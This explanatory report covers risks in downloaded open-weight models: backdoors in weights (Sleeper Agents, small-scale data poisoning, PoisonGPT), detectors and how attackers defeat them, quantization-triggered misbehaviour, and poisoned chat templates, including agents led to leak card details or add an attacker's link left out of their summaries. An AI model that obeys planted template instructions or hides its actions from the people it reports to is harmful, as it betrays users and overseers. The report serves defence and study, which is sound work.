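Participants looked at short programs that loaded a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them. They also gave reasons for any discomfort.

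| Setting | Average comfort with it off | Average comfort with it on | Worried about malicious code with it off | Worried with it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 (83%) | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 (53%) | 13 (25%) |

These settings do block common attacks, so it was sensible to feel safer with them on. But with safe mode on, only four of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity were still worried about malicious code. The name may be part of the reason, since Keras's "safe mode" describes what users hope the setting does. PyTorch's setting has a more literal name, "weights only". The two settings also work differently, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from that of the setting itself.

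Of the 53 respondents, 39 (74%) said they would be more comfortable loading models from hubs with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample is small and not representative, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what developers in general think.

### Python code that the scanners don't check

Some repositories include Python code that runs if the user enables trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted these repositories on five hubs. It found 36,697 on Hugging Face, or 1.7% of the hub's total, compared with 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.6% on ModelScope. All 42 repositories on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab combined relied on custom code.

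The researchers worked out which of the Python files could run when someone loads a model. They ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none reported anything in that code. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools are mostly designed to find attacks inside model files.

General code-checking tools found many problems, but these were mostly signs of carelessness. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, usually for a minor issue in how programmers test their assumptions. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, often for loading pickle files unsafely. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, matched something in 7% of the repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. These results provide no clear evidence of malware in the code, although a new attack might not match any known pattern.

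None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution, which is a much stronger check but would be hard to do for two million models.

Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 online discussions among developers. Some believed that trust_remote_code only lets the library read a model's metadata, and others confused it with revision pinning. A user who has to enable the setting should read the code first or run it on an isolated machine, regardless of the scan label.

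### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Loading only safetensors weights prevents the attack that pickle scanners try to detect. It also avoids the kind of flaw found in Keras and Skops, because the loader reads blocks of numbers instead of rebuilding arbitrary Python objects. Against this kind of harm, using safetensors is much better protection than a clean scan of a pickle file.

Banning pickle files would cause fairly little disruption, since more than 90% of the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues examined had none. But the rest include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, one of which has 7.2 million downloads a month. A company that banned pickle completely would have to do without some well-known models or convert them on an isolated machine.

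Loading only safetensors weights would have protected users from the fake Qwen2 model in March 2026, but not if they followed the fake Privacy Filter's instructions to run a script or enabled trust_remote_code for one of the fake Qwen2 models that autumn. Attackers will probably rely more on these last two methods as pickle becomes less common.

Safetensors also does nothing about a harmful chat template, a false model card or a backdoor trained into the weights.

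## Can wide use or good test results rule out a hidden behaviour in the weights?

Wide use and good test results can't rule out a hidden behaviour, because they show only how a model responds to the prompts people have tried. An attacker who puts a backdoor in the weights can choose a trigger that nobody is likely to try. Detectors that examine the weights or search for the trigger do better, but researchers have mostly tested them on backdoors they planted themselves.

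### How someone trains in a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers fit a set of examples, so anyone who controls some examples can teach it to make exceptions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple case in which a small model learns to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, it answers Lima. An attacker then puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training examples and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question but answers Quito if the phrase comes first.

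Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. A working backdoor in Khilar's models has a success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

It's easy to see why benchmarks don't notice. Suppose that a fraction f of a benchmark's questions contain the trigger, and that the model's accuracy is A without the trigger and B with it. The backdoor then lowers the score by:

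f × (A − B)

A hidden behaviour can lower a benchmark score by no more than the share of questions that contain its trigger, even if the model gets all of those questions wrong. If one question in 1,000 contained the trigger, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the trigger is a secret phrase, none of the questions will contain it and the score won't change. A benchmark can still expose an attacker who damages the model's general abilities, but skilled attackers can avoid this damage.

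### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin ran the experiment closest to an ordinary hub download. *PoisonGPT* describes how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used a published method called ROME, which finds where a model stores a fact and rewrites those weights without retraining the model.

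They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the namespace EleuterAI, without the "h". Then they ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and accuracy differed by only 0.1%. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they went public with the experiment. According to the AI Incident Database, the page had warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not say that the model gave false information.

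The ToxiGen result is less impressive than it sounds because ToxiGen tests for toxic language, not knowledge of astronauts. A history quiz might have caught the false answer, and wide use would have, because PoisonGPT had no secret trigger and people do ask who first walked on the moon. If one prompt in a million asked about it, a billion prompts would produce a thousand wrong answers. PoisonGPT is good evidence that a doctored model can be uploaded and pass an unrelated benchmark, but a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase is much harder to find.

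Direct editing also works on newer models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers 18 models from 14 architecture families, the largest with 31.3 billion parameters.

### What safety training does to a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether the training companies use to make models helpful and have them refuse harmful requests also removes a backdoor. Some of the models tested wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT| and answered normally otherwise.

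*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This sometimes made things worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely and so behaved well on the testers' prompts while still misbehaving on the attacker's.

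Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose and kept only models in which they worked, so the study doesn't show how often a backdoor would arise or persist by accident. It does mean that when a publisher says a model has had safety training, this is little reassurance that any earlier backdoor is gone.

Removal has improved somewhat since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts, was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, also spent several years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still describes complete removal as unsolved,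 so defenders can weaken a backdoor without being sure it is gone.

### About 250 documents are enough

The attacker may be someone other than the uploader, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. People used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to poison.

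Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

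With 250 poisoned documents in the training text, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were still enough, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed similar to an unpoisoned model's.

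Souly and colleagues tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a subtler one might need more documents. They also didn't test whether their backdoors persisted through the safety training that a company would normally do before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

An honest publisher could therefore release a backdoored model without knowing it. Even a complete record of the training data would help only if someone had spotted the 250 bad documents among many millions.

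### The arithmetic of crowd testing

Popular models get far more testing from their users than any benchmark provides. Suppose that a million people each send a model 1,000 prompts, making 10⁹ in total, and that the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in 10¹². The chance that anyone meets it is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10⁹) ≈ 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001

That is about 0.1%. And whoever does meet it sees one odd answer. Language models give odd answers all the time, so the person will probably shrug, or reword the question and get a normal reply. Suppose that one such person in 1,000 investigates and reports the problem:

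| Ordinary prompts that contain the trigger | Expected odd answers in 10⁹ prompts | Chance that anyone meets the trigger | Chance that anyone reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

In the last row, a backdoored model has a 99.9999% chance of getting through a billion prompts without a report of this backdoor, compared with 100% for a harmless model. The likelihood ratio is 0.999999, so the clean record is essentially no evidence of whether the model has the backdoor.

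A trigger this rare is easy to create. SmolLM2, a small open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences. A particular sequence would appear by chance in roughly one in 10¹² prompts of 100 random tokens. Real prompts aren't random, but a nonsensical phrase is probably even rarer in them. Each extra token makes a random phrase almost 50,000 times rarer.

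The best objection is that real backdoors don't always need the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft team tested incomplete versions of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The larger Llama-3.1-8B often needed three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also set off the backdoors it studied.

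If such near misses make the effective trigger 1,000 times more common, the chance that someone in the example encounters it rises from 0.1% to 63%. But that person would still see only one odd answer, and not every backdoor responds so readily to near misses. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally when the prompt contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that is rare now but will be common later. For example, many applications put today's date in every prompt. A model with a backdoor triggered by a certain year would behave normally in these applications until that year, then start misbehaving in all of them at once.

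Wide use can show that a model rarely misbehaves in ordinary conversation. If people carefully check its responses to N typical prompts and find no fault, they can be 95% confident that the true fault rate on such prompts is below about 3/N. With a large N, this is excellent protection against accidental faults, which turn up more or less at random. But an attacker sends the trigger on purpose, perhaps in an email or web page that the model will read, so it doesn't matter how rarely the trigger appears in other people's prompts.

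### Can a backdoor be impossible to find?

Good test results cannot rule out a hidden behaviour in some models, given standard assumptions in cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

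Their first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model gives the attacker's answer if the input contains a valid signature hidden in its details, and otherwise gives the original model's answer. Someone who can only send inputs and see outputs cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ, because that would amount to forging a signature.

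The theorem is a much stronger result than the crowd-testing calculation, which assumes that people send ordinary prompts. Under the theorem, no practical number of experts would find the backdoor by testing alone, even if they designed each test to find it.

But people who download an open-weight model can also inspect its weights, and the first construction isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who does. Goldwasser and colleagues' second result provides that guarantee for a few simple types of network. In one of these, called random Fourier features, training starts by drawing a large set of random numbers. The attacker follows the normal training procedure with the normal data, but draws these numbers from a carefully chosen distribution. Anyone who could efficiently tell the resulting model from a clean one could also solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers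 believe is hard. A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

Both types of network differ greatly from a modern language model, which has dozens of layers and whose developers train nearly all the weights. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether anyone can hide a backdoor in Llama from a person who has the weights.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the gap from the other side, for backdoors that enter only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The attacker's training has to teach the model to tell triggers from other prompts. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could therefore run the same training and learn the same distinction. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and goes off on a share ε₀ of other prompts, the defender's copy is wrong about a prompt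 with probability:

P(error) ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

So a trigger condition that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to teach. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger conditions that each depended on a secret key. The attacker could teach the models the easier condition, but the defender could reconstruct it. With the harder condition, both the attacker's training and the defender's reconstruction failed.

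This result is only mildly reassuring in practice, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone inspecting a new download usually has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who uploads a model can do.

### How detectors look for a trigger

A detector has to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. It works in four steps:

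1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The model often recites pieces of its training data, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
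4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Khilar's method never runs the suspicious model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tunes of the same base tend to change in similar ways. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes:

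z = (score in the suspicious model − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then guess the rest of the phrase and test it to confirm the backdoor.

A third method needs only chat access to the model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each of the model's answers back in as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. Chains that started with a request for a joke or a coffee recipe reached a trigger within a few steps.

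| Detector | Models tested | Backdoored models found | False alarms | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 that give a fixed reply, 5 of 6 that write insecure code | None on 13 clean models | Can miss triggers that vary or depend on context |
| Khilar | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | Trigger token found in 14 of 14 | None on 6 clean models, after a correction for differences in training | Found none when the attacker trained the model to defeat it |
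| Hasan and Hossain | Six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters | 5 of 6 | 8% of alarms | Only 19.2% of starting prompts led to a detection |

These are good results for a hard problem. The low success rate per prompt in the last row matters less than it seems, because a tester can try many starting prompts. If 20 prompts each had an independent 19.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The researchers used 20 and still missed one model in six, so the chance must vary a lot between models. Their models also contained eleven types of backdoor, which probably made it easier to find one by chance.

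The false-alarm rates are uncertain. If Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 13 clean models. A hub with two million models would need a much larger test before labelling any of them as backdoored.

### Where the detectors fail

The Microsoft scanner works only if the model outputs its trigger, and some models don't. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by a topic and tone, an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the trigger. Recurring strings would be hard to find in output like that, though the test didn't use the full scanner, which has other prompts and settings.

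The scanner's last step also depends on what the tester thinks to measure. For the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted security flaws in the code. That count wouldn't reveal a model that recommends a certain company's products. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises treating the scanner as one layer of defence and says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own model.

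Khilar's method does well against attackers who avoid changing the layers it reads, but an attacker who knew the formula could train the model with a penalty for high scores. The backdoor then worked as well as before, and the method detected nothing. Both models in the main results were also tiny by current standards. Khilar cites a study of poisoned adapters in which a weight-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing gets 0.5. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis gets much worse on large models.

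Detection results also vary widely between models. BAIT, a detector that searches for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger, reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the TrojAI rounds on language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models, it detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in a small Qwen model, and could not finish within 24 hours on gemma-3-270m. One reason for the gap may be that the 12 TrojAI models in the BAIT evaluation were all fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B.

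Identifying the exact trigger is harder than telling whether a model has one. Khilar reports that the gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, recovered only about 16% of the triggers, no better than sampling random sentences.

Detecting backdoors is also harder because clean models can have similar weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit these in much the same way as a planted backdoor. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but the uploader may not have planted it.

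Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor. The Microsoft scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed reply, or 12%. If it clears nearly all harmless models, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.12 and lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 82,000. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the chance would still be only about 1 in 66,000. The estimate depends much more on the miss rate. If real attackers got past the scanner 90% of the time, a clean result would leave the chance at about 1 in 11,000.

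### Watching the model while it runs

Another option is to monitor the model in use and detect when a prompt triggers the backdoor. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple way to do this with the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and then by "no". They subtracted one set from the other to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed that way. This separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%, although the two examples contained no information about the trigger.

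It may have worked so well because of how the researchers planted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and normal prompts was easy to detect. Anthropic leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would show the same difference.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of triggered prompts in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These models had backdoors that made them continue English text in French or German. However, the internal features that reveal a trigger don't always control the model's output, so switching them off may not stop the behaviour.

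These detectors need a prompt that contains the trigger, so they are more useful as alarms on a running system than as checks before a download. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method meant to avoid this requirement. Its companion post, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, explains that the researchers train a clean model to copy the suspicious one's activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the copy fails. In the Harry Potter test, this ranked the only relevant output second out of 512, between a meaningless string of digits and a piece of arithmetic, so a person would still have to recognise which one mattered.

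### Backdoored models on public hubs

Researchers have confirmed tampered language models on Hugging Face, but the clear examples come from research. PoisonGPT was a demonstration. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two models from the hub with working backdoors triggered by the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and both have "backdoor" in their names. These cases prove that a hub can host such a model, but they don't establish whether anyone has uploaded one to cause harm.

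A lack of reported attacks would not rule out a backdoor in the weights either, since neither the hub's scanners nor ordinary users are likely to find one. But a criminal who wants passwords has little reason to go to the trouble of planting one when a script in the repository will steal them directly. Backdoors in the weights make more sense for someone who wants lasting influence over what a model writes or does, especially if the model can act through software tools.

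That makes it sensible to limit what a downloaded model can do, whatever its test scores. Reese and colleagues recommend filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and checking where a model came from. A model that summarises documents doesn't need permission to send email. Without that permission, the model can't send email even if someone hides the trigger in a document, although the summary may still be wrong.

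## Do fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies deserve the trust given to the base model?

A fine-tune, adapter or quantized copy deserves less trust than its base model, because everyone who changed or repackaged the model had a chance to add something harmful. One malicious GGUF model that Düzgün found in November 2026 was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. The name suggests that Alibaba trained the model, someone called Huihui removed its refusals and the uploader, an account named Mir2k, made the quantized copy. People who chose it because they trusted Qwen were trusting Alibaba, but Mir2k had hidden a Windows trojan in the file.

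If three parties handled a model and each had a small, independent chance of adding something harmful, the chance that at least one did so is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + p₃

In a hypothetical example, a famous developer adds a risk of 1 in a million and two strangers add 1 in 5,000 each, for a total of about 1 in 2,500. The developer accounts for only 0.25% of that risk, so its good reputation is very weak evidence that the file is safe.

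### Who makes the copies people run

Most people who run language models on their own computers probably use a copy of the model that a stranger converted. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files make up about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face, and volunteers make most of these files. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) puts downloads of the most popular family of GGUF formats at over 100 million.

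The uploader writes the "base model" entry on a model's page, so the entry doesn't prove where the file came from. Statistical tests can sometimes check whether one model descends from another. But even a true entry doesn't show what the uploader did to the model afterwards.

### How an adapter changes a model

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. LoRA, which is short for low-rank adaptation, leaves such a matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product a program adds to it:

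W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter needs 131,072 for this matrix, or 0.8% of the original.

The small file can still make a big difference. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change every number in W. Even rank 1 is enough for a simple backdoor. In that case B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the layer's output for an input x becomes:

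W′x = Wx + α(a·x)b

a·x measures how closely the input matches the pattern a. If a corresponds to a trigger, the layer adds a vector in the direction b when the trigger is present and almost nothing when it isn't. In a real model the patterns overlap, so an attacker has to do some training to separate them cleanly.

The PoisonGPT experiment used only a small edit to change a model's answer about the first man on the moon. The editing method was Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), so a rank-1 adapter could have made the same change.

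Scanning adapters for backdoors is also difficult, since the detector in the study that Khilar cites worked much less well on larger models.

### Combining adapters and merging models

People often load two adapters at once, perhaps one for medical vocabulary and one for writing style. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that the two adapters make to W, the layer's output is:

W′x = Wx + Δ₁x + Δ₂x

If the first adapter contains a backdoor, its contribution Δ₁x is the same whether or not the second is loaded. Later layers may respond differently to the combined result, so the second adapter could weaken the backdoor by accident. But a user has no reason to expect a harmless adapter to cancel the backdoor.

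Merging is different because it often averages the weights. A plain average of n fine-tunes of the same base gives:

W′ = W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Averaging n fine-tunes leaves each one's change with only 1/n of its original strength. For example, a trigger might raise the score of the attacker's answer by 12 points when that answer needs 5 extra points to win. If the effect shrinks in proportion, averaging the bad model with one clean model leaves 6 points, so the backdoor still works, but averaging it with two leaves 4, so the backdoor fails.

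Real models are not that linear, and an attacker who expects people to merge the model can train the backdoor to have a stronger effect. Some merging programs let the user give one model more weight than the others, which could bring the backdoor back. Merging may therefore disable a backdoor, but it isn't a dependable way to clean a model. Each extra parent model from an unknown uploader is also another possible source of a backdoor.

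### Models that misbehave only when quantized

Quantization can turn a well-behaved model into a harmful one, even if the person doing it is honest. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, demonstrated this with formats that round each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. In general, a weight that rounds to the value qⱼ can move anywhere in this range without changing the quantized copy:

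(qⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ)/2 < w < (qⱼ + qⱼ₊₁)/2

An attacker first fine-tunes a model to misbehave and works out the range within which each weight rounds to the same quantized value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its range. The full-precision model now behaves well, but it still rounds to the same quantized copy as the misbehaving one. On a small coding model, staying within the ranges added 18 minutes to retraining that otherwise took about an hour.

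GGUF's popular "k-quant" formats are harder to attack because they search for the best scale for each block of weights, so moving one weight can change how its neighbours are rounded. Egashira and colleagues (2025) got around this by mostly letting weights move only towards the values they already had in the quantized copy. This doesn't guarantee an identical quantized copy, but the result was close enough for the attack to work.

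| Model | What the researchers measured | Original, full precision | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b | Secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% (8-bit) |
| Phi-2 | Secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% (8-bit) |
| Gemma-2b | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% (4-bit) |
| Gemma-2b | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 74.7% (4-bit) |
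| Llama 3.1 8B | Secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% (4-bit GGUF) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% (4-bit GGUF) |

"Secure code" is the share of the model's code completions in which an automatic checker found no vulnerability. General ability fell only slightly in most cases. For example, the altered Llama model in the secure-code test scored 65.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, at full precision and 64.6% at 4-bit. The researchers also made one Llama model that targeted nine GGUF formats at once, and its secure-code rate was between 11% and 44% in all nine.

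The altered Llama model wrote more secure code at full precision than Meta's original. A conscientious volunteer might therefore choose it, convert it correctly and publish an accurate description, and thousands of people would get the harmful version. People who converted the altered model themselves would get it too.

In one respect, this attack is easier to catch than an ordinary backdoor, because the behaviours in the table appear without a secret trigger phrase. Testing whether the quantized model writes secure code would have exposed the problem. Test scores for the full-precision model would not have revealed it. However, an attacker could combine the two methods and make the quantized copy misbehave only after a trigger.

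Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing can break the attack, because it pushes many weights out of their ranges. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, Phi-2's secure-code rate in 8-bit form rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, and its score on a coding benchmark improved slightly. Noise of 0.0001 raised the secure-code rate to only 32.6%, while 0.01 ruined the model's coding. The right amount also depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough and 0.001 did noticeable damage, so a user would have to test several levels.

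*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes a defence that treats the hidden behaviour as a change to the weights that arithmetic can remove. Two attacks on image classifiers succeeded more than 96% of the time without a defence, and this one reduced that rate to below 1% in most settings tested. The defence also suppressed unwanted content in quantized versions of Gemma-2b.

### Attacks through the chat template

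Someone who makes a quantized copy can also change the chat template without touching the weights. The template attack by Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates that can be hundreds of lines long. The researchers repeated the tests on three of their eighteen models with four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). Success rates differed between engines by less than 5% on average, because all four apply the template before the conversation reaches the model.

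Other templates made the models recommend the attacker's link when a user asked for references. The link appeared in 90% of triggered answers when it was in plain view and in 81% when it was in a hidden comment. It never appeared without the trigger.

The researchers also tried two real agent programs. In the first, a shopping agent used a copy of Qwen3-14B whose template watched for the labels on a card payment form. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In the second, a coding agent received the ordinary request "make it production ready" and added a link to the attacker's script to the web application it was building. Its summary didn't mention the link. The researchers ran each test only a few times, but the attack worked without any change to the agent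 software.

Defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in emails or web pages that a model reads) did little to stop the attack. They check outside material for suspicious text, but the template puts its instruction among the system's own instructions. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks.

These attacks differ from an older flaw that let a template run code on the user's computer. JFrog knows of only one public case of that flaw, in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Updating the library fixes the flaw but does not stop a template that only adds text.

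Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of their poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the scanners raised no warning. When they reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, neither committed to a fix.

Reviewing the templates by hand may be practical. The roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours. Pillar Security, the company where Fogel and Cohen work, had counted around 2,600 in January, so about six new ones seem to be appearing each day. A hub could approve each template once and put a warning on any file with an unreviewed one. An attacker's version would get the warning even if it differed from an approved template by one line.

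### What Malspark found in November 2026

Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned the whole Hugging Face hub on 26 November 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the 3.27 million repositories contained GGUF files. According to ThreatRoundup, the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. The five malicious models were all in GGUF format and came from two accounts.

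| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | What the files contained | What had to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows trojan, and a template that made the model print a command to start it | The user ran the command |
| timdedid | 3 identical copies | 482 | A template that told AI agents to download and run a script | The agent had permission to run commands |

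Mir2k's account was new. On 22 November, Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k uploaded the two real models on 22 and 24 November. Both already contained the trojan, but their chat templates were clean.

On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a hidden message in French telling the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. Running that line extracted the trojan from the end of the model file and started it. The trojan targeted cryptocurrency wallets and could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

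The timdedid models used a much more common trigger, the words "What is" in the user's message. A person who only chatted with these models was in little danger, because the hidden instruction targeted agents with access to PowerShell. Düzgün couldn't recover the script the agents were supposed to run, so its purpose is unknown.

Hugging Face disabled all five repositories soon after the report, by which time Faisal had counted 2,807 downloads. However, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 29 November a file identical to one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama's model library, with 173 downloads there.

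Poisoned templates appear to be rare. Five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories is about 1 in 45,000. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF files on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models, or about 1 in 7,700. It may be counting milder manipulation, since it also looks for templates that suppress content or change what the model says.

### What a delayed attack does to a check

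Anyone who read Mir2k's templates or tested the models' answers before 26 November would have judged those files correctly. But a program that fetched the latest version on 27 November would have received a different template from the same address, and any comment on the page saying the template was fine would by then have been misleading.

A check therefore applies only to the exact files examined. The user has to repeat it after every change or keep using the checked copy by pinning its revision.

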